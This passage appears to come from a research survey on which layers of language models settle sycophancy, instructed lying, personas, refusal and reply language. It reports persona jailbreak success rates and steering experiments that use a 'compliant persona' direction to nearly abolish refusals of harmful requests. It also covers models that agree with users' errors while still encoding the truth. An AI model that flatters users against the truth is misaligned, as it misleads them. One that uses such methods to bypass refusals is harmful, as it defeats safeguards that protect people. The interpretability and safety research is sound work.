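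Qwen3-8B is a better test than Gemma of whether the error signal is present when the model agrees with a user's mistake. Gemma usually corrected the user, so its average signal may come mainly from those cases, whereas Qwen always agreed. A probe that Pandey trained to tell right from wrong opinions in Qwen also separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. Information about the error was therefore present while Qwen agreed. However, Qwen scored exactly 50 per cent on the true-or-false task, so it may have been giving the same answer to every prompt rather than deferring to the user.

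The evidence for a strict override is weaker. Pandey used the logit lens to compare prompts where the model agreed with a wrong opinion to prompts where it disagreed, and tracked the gap between the two groups' average scores across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and shrank to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B it peaked only at layer 30 of 32, and in Llama-3.1-70B it grew until the last of 80 layers. Pandey takes the pattern in the two smaller models to mean that they detect the error and then override it.

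But a gap between two averages doesn't show which answer either group favoured. If the averages were 30 and 10 at the peak and 14 and 5 at the output, the gap would shrink from 20 to 9 without either group changing its preference. To show an override, one would have to find that the correct answer had led at an earlier layer on the same prompts where the model ended up agreeing.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's steering results are also evidence against the idea that pressure merely hides a finished answer. At layer 19, they reset the 100 features that pressure had changed most to their usual values in clean runs. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. Resetting only the features that pressure had weakened produced most of the effect, while resetting only those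 it had strengthened did almost nothing. Pressure seems to weaken the features that normally support the right answer. However, layer 19 comes just after the critical window, so a reset there may be too late to undo some of the damage.

Sycophancy and peer pressure in Llama-3.1-8B are therefore better described as cases where the model never favoured the right answer. The wrong answer gains its lead in the same layers where the model would otherwise have settled on the right one, and no measurement shows the right one ahead before then. This is compatible with Pandey's finding that the model represents the error, because a model can encode that a user is wrong without that information determining its answer. Training can apparently change how much the information affects the answer. Sycophancy fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent between Llama-3.1-70B and its retrained successor, Llama-3.3-70B, while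 the overlap between the two sets of heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72.

Instructed lying is different, since a model that is wrong 98 per cent of the time on easy questions has to compute the truth to avoid it. Llama-2-70b-chat does this in the first third of its layers, long before any answer is visible, so it would be wrong here too to say that the truth is overridden at the last moment. Later layers were seen to undo a preference for the right answer only with false demonstrations, mainly in GPT-J, and this accounted for only part of the effect. Models trained to give false answers might behave differently again, and that case belongs with the question of monitoring.

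## Where a persona is represented and how it affects refusal

A persona is the character a chat model speaks as. This is normally the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be, but a prompt can make it answer as a pirate, a janitor or an expert with no restrictions. Many jailbreaks assign the model a character who would not refuse. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried such jailbreaks on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They got harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when they asked the questions without assigning a character.

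### The model's character and its picture of the user

A model represents the person it is talking to as well as the character it plays, and researchers can easily confuse the two in an experiment. The expertise signal that Okamoto and Sarti tracked in Llama-3.3-70B describes the user, whereas an instruction such as "you are a patient teacher" describes the model. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) separates the two by defining two directions for a trait, one from prompts in which the model has the trait and one from prompts in which the user has it.

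A model may also mark which words are its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares activations for the same text when it appears as the assistant's message, the user's message or a system message (the developer's instructions), and describes them as

$$h \approx c + \mathbf{1}[r = A]\,u + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the content, $u$ is an offset that appears only if the role $r$ is the assistant's, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. A model has this offset at a given layer if the assistant's version of a text is separated from the other two versions. The offset marks authorship but not which character the assistant is playing, and later layers may or may not use it.

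### Extracting a persona direction

Researchers usually find a persona direction with the "persona vectors" method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter writes five pairs of system prompts for each trait, with one prompt in each pair calling for the trait and the other suppressing it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, giving 200 replies per trait. The persona vector at a layer is the mean activation over the tokens of the replies with the trait, minus the mean over the replies without it.

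Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer to find where steering worked best. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, it was layer 20 for most traits (a relative depth of 0.71) and layer 16 for making up facts (0.57). In Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 16 of 32 (0.50). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also steered OLMo-3-7B at layer 16 for most traits and at layer 20 for humour, but with settings chosen to keep the text coherent. The preferred layer for steering may therefore be the one where it disrupts the text least.

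The choice of layer also depends on whether the aim is to strengthen or weaken a trait. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that the layers that raise sycophancy most tend to differ from the layers that lower it most. The layer with the largest combined range was layer 13 in OLMo-3-7B and layer 12 in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, at relative depths of 0.41 and 0.38. But the paper reports that the strongest steering effects cluster around layer 20.

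Lu and colleagues studied whole characters instead of single traits. They had each model play 275 roles and, for each role, averaged the activations over the replies in which a judge model recognised it. In all three models, these averages differed mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. They then defined the Assistant Axis at each layer as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean over the other roles.

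Adding a multiple of this axis at a middle layer changed how fully a model took on a role. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, its reply normally named Alibaba as its developer. Steering it away from the assistant end of the axis changed the reply to a claim that it was born in São Paulo. The axis seems to exist largely before chat training, because the base version of Gemma 2 27B showed nearly the same main differences between roles when it processed the chat model's replies.

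Averaging activations over reply tokens captures the effect of text already written in character as well as whatever produced the character. By the tenth word of a pirate's reply, for example, the model has nine words of pirate talk to continue. A direction measured at the end of the prompt avoids this, but it may include information about the opening words the model is about to write.

### Reading a persona and finding the heads that write it

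Two probing studies found personas at very different depths. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) instructed 11 models to answer questions in a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable way. At each layer, they measured how much information a linear probe could extract from the activations about which of the three personalities the prompt had asked for. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this information averaged 0.42 in layers 0 to 3, 0.88 in layers 4 to 7, 1.04 in layers 8 to 11 and about 1.10 from layer 12 on.

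Ju and colleagues describe this as a rapid rise over layers 5 to 12, followed by a plateau. The plateau is almost exactly the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.0986, which is the most a probe can gain with three equally common labels. (The paper's formula uses base-2 logarithms, but the numbers fit natural ones.) The probe is therefore nearly perfect by a relative depth of about 0.4, so the curve cannot show any later development. The prompt also states the personality, so the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than a character the model has adopted.

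*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. The researchers gave three 32-layer models statements typical or untypical of 14 personas, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", and recorded the activations at the last token of each statement. The models only read these descriptions and did not reply in character, so the result concerns how they represent such text.

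The methods also measure different things. Cintas and colleagues looked for the directions along which activations vary most, and found the clearest separation between personas in the last layer. A trained probe can use a direction with little variance, so it may find a persona many layers earlier. This difference between methods would matter even more for refusal, because Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B is in the lowest tenth of the model's directions by variance, while a persona direction has ordinary to high variance.

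Izawa and colleagues looked for the components that write the persona by comparing the directions of persona vectors computed before and after every attention and feed-forward block. The direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block, and then stayed nearly constant to the output. The sharp turn was at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (0.71 of the model's depth) and at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.44).

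Three attention heads in each of these blocks contributed most to all six traits tested, which ranged from evil to humorous. In most conditions, steering only these heads kept the text more coherent than steering the whole residual stream. When Izawa and colleagues disabled the strongest heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 of Qwen, the model showed much less of the trait its prompt asked for, while its score on a test of factual knowledge stayed stable. Disabling random heads had no such effect on the trait.

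These results locate a step that both models need to produce an assigned style, but relying on a single step may be specific to smaller models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had such heads in several layers, and Gemma's persona vectors changed direction sharply more than once. Because the vectors come from complete replies, the heads may also help continue a style that earlier tokens in the reply established.

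### From the kind of speaker to the individual character

A model could determine that it is role-playing before it determines which role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for this order in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They compared the default assistant with four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. Using sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 17 and 22, they selected features that distinguished these settings and steered each feature to test its effect.

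| Layer | 9 | 17 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Features that set a tone | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Features that add a concept, such as teaching or animals | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Features present in the assistant and all four characters | 24 | 20 | 9 |

At layer 9, the features mostly concerned who would speak and whether the model would describe a character from outside or speak as one. One feature was active in 8 per cent of the assistant's replies, but in at least 91 per cent of each character's replies and in every story the user requested. Suppressing this feature made the model comment on how it would play the part instead of playing it. At layer 17, the characters took on recognisable styles, such as a childlike tone for the dog, and at layer 22 their concepts became more specific.

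The four assigned characters also kept features of the assistant, including one for validating the user's feelings that was active in nearly every reply from each character. Characters in stories mostly lacked these features. In this model, role-play therefore seems to add a character to the assistant rather than replace the assistant.

The kind of speaker is readable at layer 9, the earliest layer Danilov and colleagues examined, so it may become readable earlier. When they steered features at layer 9, the effect on the difference between assistant and role-play activations peaked around layer 20. Later layers therefore amplified the change, which means layer 9 is not a commitment depth.

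### Whether a persona has a commitment depth

None of these studies has established the depth at which a model commits to a persona. Danilov and colleagues left out layer 29, at a relative depth of 0.85, because steering there had little effect on the text. The persona could already be settled by that layer, but the weak effect could just as easily come from the method, since a change made there has only five more layers to spread through.

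Other interventions still work at similar depths. Lu and colleagues limited how far a model could move from its default character by setting a floor on its position along the Assistant Axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula raises the activation's component along the axis $v$ to the threshold $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B (0.72 to 0.83 of the model's depth) and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (0.70 to 0.89). Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

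Lu and colleagues chose these layers because they gave the best balance between safety and ability. The result shows that an intervention in the last third of the layers can still change how the model behaves in character, but not that the persona forms there. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, perhaps because the layers in between partly undo each correction.

The more serious difficulty is that a persona spans many tokens, and at each new token the model can restore the persona from the earlier text or change it.

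Some evidence suggests that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends most on the user's latest message. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that this message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the change from its previous position. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the default assistant, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away from it.

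Danilov and colleagues found something similar with features that elicit the assistant persona. Steering with these features worked even after a character had replied, but only if it covered at least part of a later user turn. The model apparently updates its representation of who is speaking while it processes the user's text.

How quickly the character changes depends on the model. When users expressed strong emotions, Gemma-3-4B immediately began speaking in a theatrical, immersed way, whereas Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely drifted. Replacing the earlier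 session with a summary did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens moved every model back towards the assistant's usual manner.

These findings fit the persona selection model, a theory that *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses. According to this theory, chat training makes the assistant far more likely than other characters but doesn't remove them, so later text can make another character more likely again.

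A change of character in one turn can affect refusal in the next. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B answer an unrelated question in one of 275 roles and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The particular role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon.

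### How the user's persona affects refusal

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) examined how a model represents the user, before researchers studied how the model's own character affects refusal inside the network. Llama 2 13B Chat answered 39 per cent of 100 requests that a language model had reworded to sound less harmful. The researchers also computed directions for user traits such as altruistic, curious, selfish and power-seeking.

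Steering worked best at layer 13 of 40, a relative depth of 0.33. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user raised the response rate to 52 per cent, compared with about 42 per cent for subtracting a refusal direction. Describing the user to the model in words was less effective, and curiosity was the only favourable trait that clearly increased the response rate. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the model is suspicious of users who describe themselves as good.

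The effects of the selfish and refusal directions are hard to separate because the two had a cosine similarity of 0.88 at layer 13, so subtracting one largely subtracts the other. The method may explain part of this similarity, since every direction came from multiple-choice questions answered "Yes" or "No", and directions that favoured "Yes" resembled each other regardless of the trait. The selfish direction's greater effect could come from the small part it doesn't share with the refusal direction, or from a difference in length between the two.

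The model's interpretation of requests gives better evidence that the user's persona matters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied activations from a steered request into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motive. When they subtracted the selfish direction, the model explained a request for misinformation about a current event as an interest in a "fictional study" that would make readers think critically. It also became more likely to call the user's motives good than bad. A more favourable interpretation of the user may therefore make the request seem less harmful before the model decides whether to refuse.

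A persona may have a modest effect on refusal in ordinary prompts. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability in 16 models and counted refusals of harmless tasks (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025). The personas mattered less in more capable models, and the choice of model and task strongly influenced refusals. They conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects.

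### Characters that do not refuse

Persona jailbreaks change the model's activations in a recognisable way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to prompts assigning a jailbreak character. Its peak activation distinguished these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that successful persona jailbreaks raised activations along an "evil" direction in a model fine-tuned to be evil, while failed direct requests did not. This is weaker evidence because the activations are averaged over the replies, and only the successful attacks produced harmful text. A difference would therefore appear even if the persona had not caused the compliance.

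*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives some causal evidence that a persona is more than a lack of refusal. A role-play attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time when the refusal direction was amplified, and 17.5 per cent of the time when the persona direction was also removed. But the argument for a second direction applies to non-transformer models, where the persona direction points partly against the refusal direction. In the transformers tested, the two directions were aligned.

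Zhong and Li tested the interaction between persona and refusal in two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote eight instructions to give complete, direct answers and eight to withhold information. They subtracted the mean activation under the second set from the mean under the first, both measured at the end of the prompt, and called the result the "compliant persona" direction. They added this direction at layer 20 of both models, a relative depth of 0.63 in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen, while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

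In some conditions, they also ablated the persona direction at one layer, and in others they added the refusal direction. They identified refusals with a keyword search and counted a remaining reply as harmful if either of two safety classifiers flagged it.

| Condition | Llama refused | Llama harmful | Llama neither | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
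| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |
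| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14, persona removed at layer 22 | 31.9% | 61.3% | 6.7% | 69.3% |

The persona nearly eliminated Llama's refusals, but fewer than half of the replies became harmful. Zhong and Li call replies that were neither refusals nor harmful "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off topic. The category is probably broader, because it includes 25.9 per cent of Qwen's replies without any steering, and both models stayed fully coherent on 50 harmless prompts with the persona added. Some of the "degenerate" replies may be harmless answers, or refusals that the keyword search missed.

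Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal and that the persona prevents its expression in the late layers. They base this on two results: removing the persona worked better at layers 20 to 22 than at layers 18 and 24, and adding refusal in early layers failed.

### Which removals are informative

Refusal would have stayed low in the layer 18 result wherever in the model the persona acts, because the experiment removes the persona direction at layer 18 and adds it afterwards, at layer 20, so the removal cannot undo the addition. (The table row uses the words "then removed" only to match the other rows.)

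Removal at layer 20 follows directly after the addition. If $\hat{v}$ is the persona direction with length 1 and $\alpha$ is the amount added, the two steps together give

$$(h + \alpha\hat{v}) - \big((h + \alpha\hat{v})\cdot\hat{v}\big)\hat{v} = h - (h\cdot\hat{v})\hat{v}$$

The added vector cancels completely, whatever its size, so the model differs from the unsteered one only in lacking the activation's own component along $\hat{v}$. The return to 96.8 per cent therefore confirms that the code works, but does not show that layer 20 has a special role. It also suggests that Llama's refusals do not normally depend on this component, since removing it left them almost unchanged.

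The later removals indicate when the persona affects refusal. In Llama, removal at layer 22 recovered 88 per cent of the lost refusals, and removal at layer 24 recovered 50 per cent. The persona had therefore had little of its effect on refusal after two layers, but about half of it after four. In Qwen, removal at layer 22 brought refusals slightly above the original rate, while removal at layer 24 recovered 17 per cent of the lost refusals. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no such effect, so the recovery is not explained simply by removing part of the activation.

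This pattern shows how many layers the added vector takes to change the outcome, and that number may depend on where the experimenter adds it. A persona added at layer 10 might affect refusal by layer 14, or not until layer 22. Only the second result would support a fixed late stage at which persona controls refusal. An experiment could distinguish the two by adding the persona at several layers and removing it at each later one.

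The failure of early refusal steering is also inconclusive. When Zhong and Li removed the persona at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9 per cent of requests. Also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 lowered this to 31.9 per cent, although it was supposed to increase refusals. They acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate kind of failure. Their measures of harm also gave conflicting results. With refusal added at layer 14 and no persona removal, one classifier labelled 98 per cent of Llama's replies unsafe, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them.

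The direction may not represent a persona at all. The instructions for the opposite of "compliant" are to refuse, deflect and treat every question as dangerous, so the direction contrasts answering with refusing by design. At the prompt-end position, it may also include the difference between the opening words of an answer and those of a refusal. Adding the direction could then make the model start an answer without changing which character it plays.

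Adding a long enough persona vector could directly cancel the increase that a harmful request causes along the refusal direction, even when the cosine between the two directions is small and negative. Zhong and Li argue against this explanation because the cosine is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But if a harmful request raises the activation along the refusal direction by 5 units, adding a persona vector 30 units long with a cosine of −0.18 lowers it by 5.4 units, which cancels the whole increase. Removing the part of the persona vector that lies along the refusal direction before adding it would test this explanation.

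The cosines also need a stricter baseline. Zhong and Li compare them with random directions, whose cosines stay below 0.045 in absolute value. But Reblitz-Richardson found that activations near the end of Llama's prompt vary along only about ten effective dimensions, and that the cosine between two other directions there could reach about 0.5 by chance. A value of −0.18 may therefore not show that persona and refusal oppose each other, or that they are unusually separate.

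### How Llama can commit early and still change its reply

In Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiment, removing harmful content no longer had a reliable effect on Llama-3.1-8B's refusal signal at layer 16. Zhong and Li nearly eliminated refusals in the same model by intervening from layer 20. These results are compatible because the interventions change different things. By layer 16, the model has apparently converted the harmful content into a refusal signal, so later layers no longer depend on the content. They still turn that signal into words, and a vector that weakens the signal or favours an answer can interfere with this step.

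The interventions also differ in strength and duration. Reblitz-Richardson exchanged activations between two real prompts, which kept the change within the model's normal range, and measured an internal signal. Zhong and Li added a vector three times as long as their reference vector at each token the model processed, and counted complete replies. An intervention that continues through the reply can succeed where a single change to the prompt fails. Llama's commitment depth is therefore about 0.5 for removing harmful content, but later than 0.63 for adding the compliant direction.

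An ordinary role-play prompt might work differently from both of these, because it is present from the first layer and can affect how the model interprets a request before any refusal signal forms. It can also change the reply without changing the refusal rate much. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant, harmful replies to persona jailbreaks became much rarer, but refusals increased only slightly and only in some models. Without steering, Llama 3.3 70B, playing an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. With steering, it still answered, but recommended boycotts and reports to regulators.

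## Where the language of the reply is settled

The language of a reply is easier to trace than its persona, because a single word is usually enough to identify it. Researchers can therefore follow it through the layers with the logit lens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the lens on Meta's Llama-2 models and found that the middle layers favour an English word even when the model is about to write its Chinese equivalent. Researchers still disagree about whether this means Llama-2 works in English. Patching experiments suggest that a model can represent the language of its reply well before the lens shows it.

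### English words in the middle layers

About 90 per cent of Llama-2's training text was English and 0.13 per cent was Chinese. Wendler and colleagues gave the model prompts with one obvious next word. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" with a blank for the Chinese word for "flower". The Chinese word and its English counterpart were each a single token, so the logit lens gave a probability for both at every layer.

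In the 80-layer model, neither word had any noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. English dominated in layers 41 to 70 and Chinese in layers 71 to 80. The 32-layer and 40-layer models showed the same order, and English also came first when the target was German, French or Russian. But when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

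The lens detects only the part of a vector that aligns with the model's output vectors for tokens. Wendler and colleagues measured this alignment on a scale where 100 per cent is typical of the output vectors. It stayed near 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to about 30 per cent. The lens therefore misses much of what the middle layers hold, possibly including the information that the answer has to be in Chinese. A tuned lens, trained to match the final output, might have hidden the English signal the researchers were looking for.

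### Working language, shared concepts or artefact

The most literal explanation is that Llama-2 translates its input into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers work with language-independent concepts. These concepts lie closest to English words because most of the training text was English, so the lens decodes them as English. A third possibility is that the English comes mainly from the lens, and that another way of reading the same vectors would show another language.

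A model does not need to go through English to write in another language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 40-layer models. Llama-2 went through English when it wrote Japanese. Swallow, a version of Llama-2 with further training mostly on Japanese, showed both English and Japanese in its middle layers. In LLM-jp, whose training text was half English and half Japanese, English nearly disappeared when the model repeated or filled in Japanese words. When LLM-jp wrote Chinese, Japanese was more probable than English in the middle layers, but when it wrote French, English was more probable. The intermediate language seems to depend on both the training text and the target language.

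The evidence is less clear for Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) reports that several languages were active at layers 20 to 27 of 32 when the model translated from English to Chinese, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was the strongest, but this may be partly because the model was translating an English word. Across 54 translation tasks in three models, the output language affected the intermediate probabilities of 12 of 13 languages, while the input language affected those of only seven.

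The language favoured in the middle layers may also depend on model size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. In the middle layers, the smaller models favoured the English wording of the answers, whereas the larger ones leaned towards the language of the prompt. Lim and colleagues then shifted the activations towards English by adding the average difference between activations on English and non-English prompts. This improved the smaller models' answers, and subtracting the difference made answers considerably worse. Being close to English therefore seems to help these models reason, which would be surprising if the English were only an artefact of the lens.

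*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) also gives causal evidence that languages share concepts in the model. The researchers recorded Llama-2-7B's vectors for a word such as "book" in several languages, averaged them, and put the average in place of another word's vectors in a French-to-Chinese prompt. The model wrote "book" in Chinese, and averaging improved its translations. If each language had its own separate version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. This rules out fully separate concepts, but English could still be the working language, because the average would also make sense if the model first converted every word into something like English.

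### Three probes on the same vectors

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested the third explanation by applying three probes to the same activations: the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model. The mixture model learns which region of activation space each language occupies at each layer, then estimates which region a new vector belongs to.

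On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English far more weight than the other two probes did, and both of those favoured the language of the question. The disagreement was largest in moderately multilingual models. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's layers, for instance, the logit lens still showed a lot of English, while the mixture model already favoured the question's language. In Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the main models compared, the mixture model sometimes favoured a language other than the question's, but this was almost never English.

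Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the probes capture different aspects of multilingual processing, and that nobody can say which is right because there is no known true answer to compare them with. The two kinds of result needn't conflict. The mixture model learns from vectors of text that the language model is reading, so it indicates which language that text resembles. A vector could recognizably come from a Turkish question and still be closest to English output words.

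Their evidence also has little direct bearing on the reply. For the exam questions, they measured the vectors around the middle of the prompt, not at its end. Finding out when the language of the reply becomes fixed also requires an intervention, and none of the three probes involves one.

### Separating the language from the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, designed such an intervention using translations that a model does well in one direction and badly in another. For example, a model might translate a Hindi sentence well into English but translate a Kashmiri sentence with the same meaning badly into Chinese. The two runs share their content but differ in language.

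The prompt gives five example translations, then the source sentence, and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer copied the vector at that last colon from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. They made this edit only while the model was predicting the first token of the translation, though later tokens could still attend to the altered position.

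If the failing run then produces better text, the copied vector may have supplied the sentence's meaning, the target language or both. To distinguish these, Qian and Scherrer compared four donors, meaning four sources for the inserted vector:

| Donor | What the failing run receives at the final colon | Source of any sentence content in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The vector from the successful run on the same sentence | The same sentence |
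| Shuffled | The vector from a successful run on a different sentence | A different sentence |
| Mean | The average over all successful runs, scaled to normal length | Almost none, since averaging blurs it |
| Mean difference | Its own vector plus the average difference between successful and failing runs | The failing run itself |

All four donors contain whatever the successful runs have in common, including their target language, so an effect that all four produce cannot depend on the particular sentence. Once the vector contains the sentence's meaning, the matched donor should start to do better than the shuffled one, which supplies the wrong meaning.

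Of the 22 pairs of translation directions, seven share a target language, so the patch can improve the content but cannot change the output language. Nine share a source language, and any change mainly concerns the target language. The remaining six differ in both source and target.

### English first, content next, other languages last

In the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching did almost nothing before layer 15. Qian and Scherrer then looked at the six pairs in which the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. They scored the patched output by its overlap in characters and words with a correct English translation. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain from patching rose from 6–8 points to 28–32 points with every donor. The matched and shuffled donors differed by only 0.02 points at layer 16.

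At that layer, a vector from an unrelated sentence made the model translate the source sentence into English. This is possible because the vector supplies the output language, while later layers can still read the content of the source sentence through attention. Across the six pairs, 68 to 94 per cent of outputs were in English.

Content followed one layer later, at layer 17. In the pairs with the same target, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor made it 2.4 points worse. The gap between them had been under half a point at layer 16. A vector from the wrong sentence worsens the translation at layer 17 because it now includes some of that sentence's meaning.

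A reading-comprehension test gave the same layer. Qian and Scherrer chose multiple-choice questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, then copied the vector at the end of the prompt. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at about 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Since two such different tasks gave the same layer, the layer is unlikely to be specific to translation.

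Targets other than English mostly took over later, at layers 22 to 24, and less often. When the failing run was supposed to write Khmer and the successful one wrote Chinese, at most 44 per cent of outputs changed to Chinese. Well-resourced languages in Latin script, however, took over early, as English did. Almost any other language also displaced Kashmiri early, at layer 17, because Gemma writes Kashmiri so poorly.

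Qian and Scherrer interpret the early stage as a default to English that the model later replaces with the requested language. The patching result alone doesn't establish this. If every run carried the same English signal at layer 16, inserting it from another run would change nothing. The vectors at that layer must already differ depending on whether the target is English, so Gemma has distinguished English from other targets by then.

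The evidence for an English default comes mainly from the logit lens. When Gemma translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent at layer 33. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 10 per cent or less through layer 23, reached 38 per cent at layer 24 and ended at 97 per cent. This fits a late switch to the target language, but the source sentences were English, so some of the English words may come from the source rather than from a default.

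### Replications in Qwen and Llama

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on the base versions of two other models and found the same order:

| Model | Layers | English takes over | Content takes effect | Specific non-English target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 (0.47) | 17 (0.50) | 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 (0.56) | 19 (0.59) | 28 (0.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (0.41) | 14 (0.44) | 24 (0.75) |

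The numbers in brackets are relative depths. In Llama the stages are less distinct, because the effect of English donors builds up over layers 10 to 13 instead of jumping. At layer 13, the matched donor was also better than the shuffled one by 0.7 points, out of an effect of about 47, so a little content may already be present.

The last column is the least certain. It comes from two pairs of closely related targets, Nynorsk and Swedish, and Ukrainian and Russian. In Gemma, at most 12 per cent of outputs changed from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. The layer given is a median over only the outputs that changed, so it describes a small minority of cases.

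### Why related languages resist the patch

In Gemma, 50 sparse-autoencoder features at layers 24 and 25 accounted for 91 to 95 per cent of the average difference in activations between two related target languages. But adding or removing such features at the final colon, or copying the whole vector, hardly ever changed the output language. For English, copying the whole vector did change the output language, but steering with selected features did not, and the top 50 features explained only about half of the relevant difference at layers 15 and 16.

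Qian and Scherrer point out that the information may be at other token positions or may need to be changed at several layers. Another possible explanation is that the patch acts directly only on the first token, and many sentences in Nynorsk and Swedish can begin with the same word, such as "Han" for "he". After such a word, nothing in the output favours Swedish, and the prompt still specifies Nynorsk. An English first word, however, makes the model more likely to continue in English. Repeating the patch at every generated token would test this explanation. Similarly, repeated steering produced refusals in Sarvam-30B when a single injection did not.

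The results also may not carry over directly to chat. In the prompts for these base models, the name of the target language came immediately before the patched colon. A chat model often has to infer the language from the user's message, and it may do so at other positions or layers.

### An early language signal behind late words

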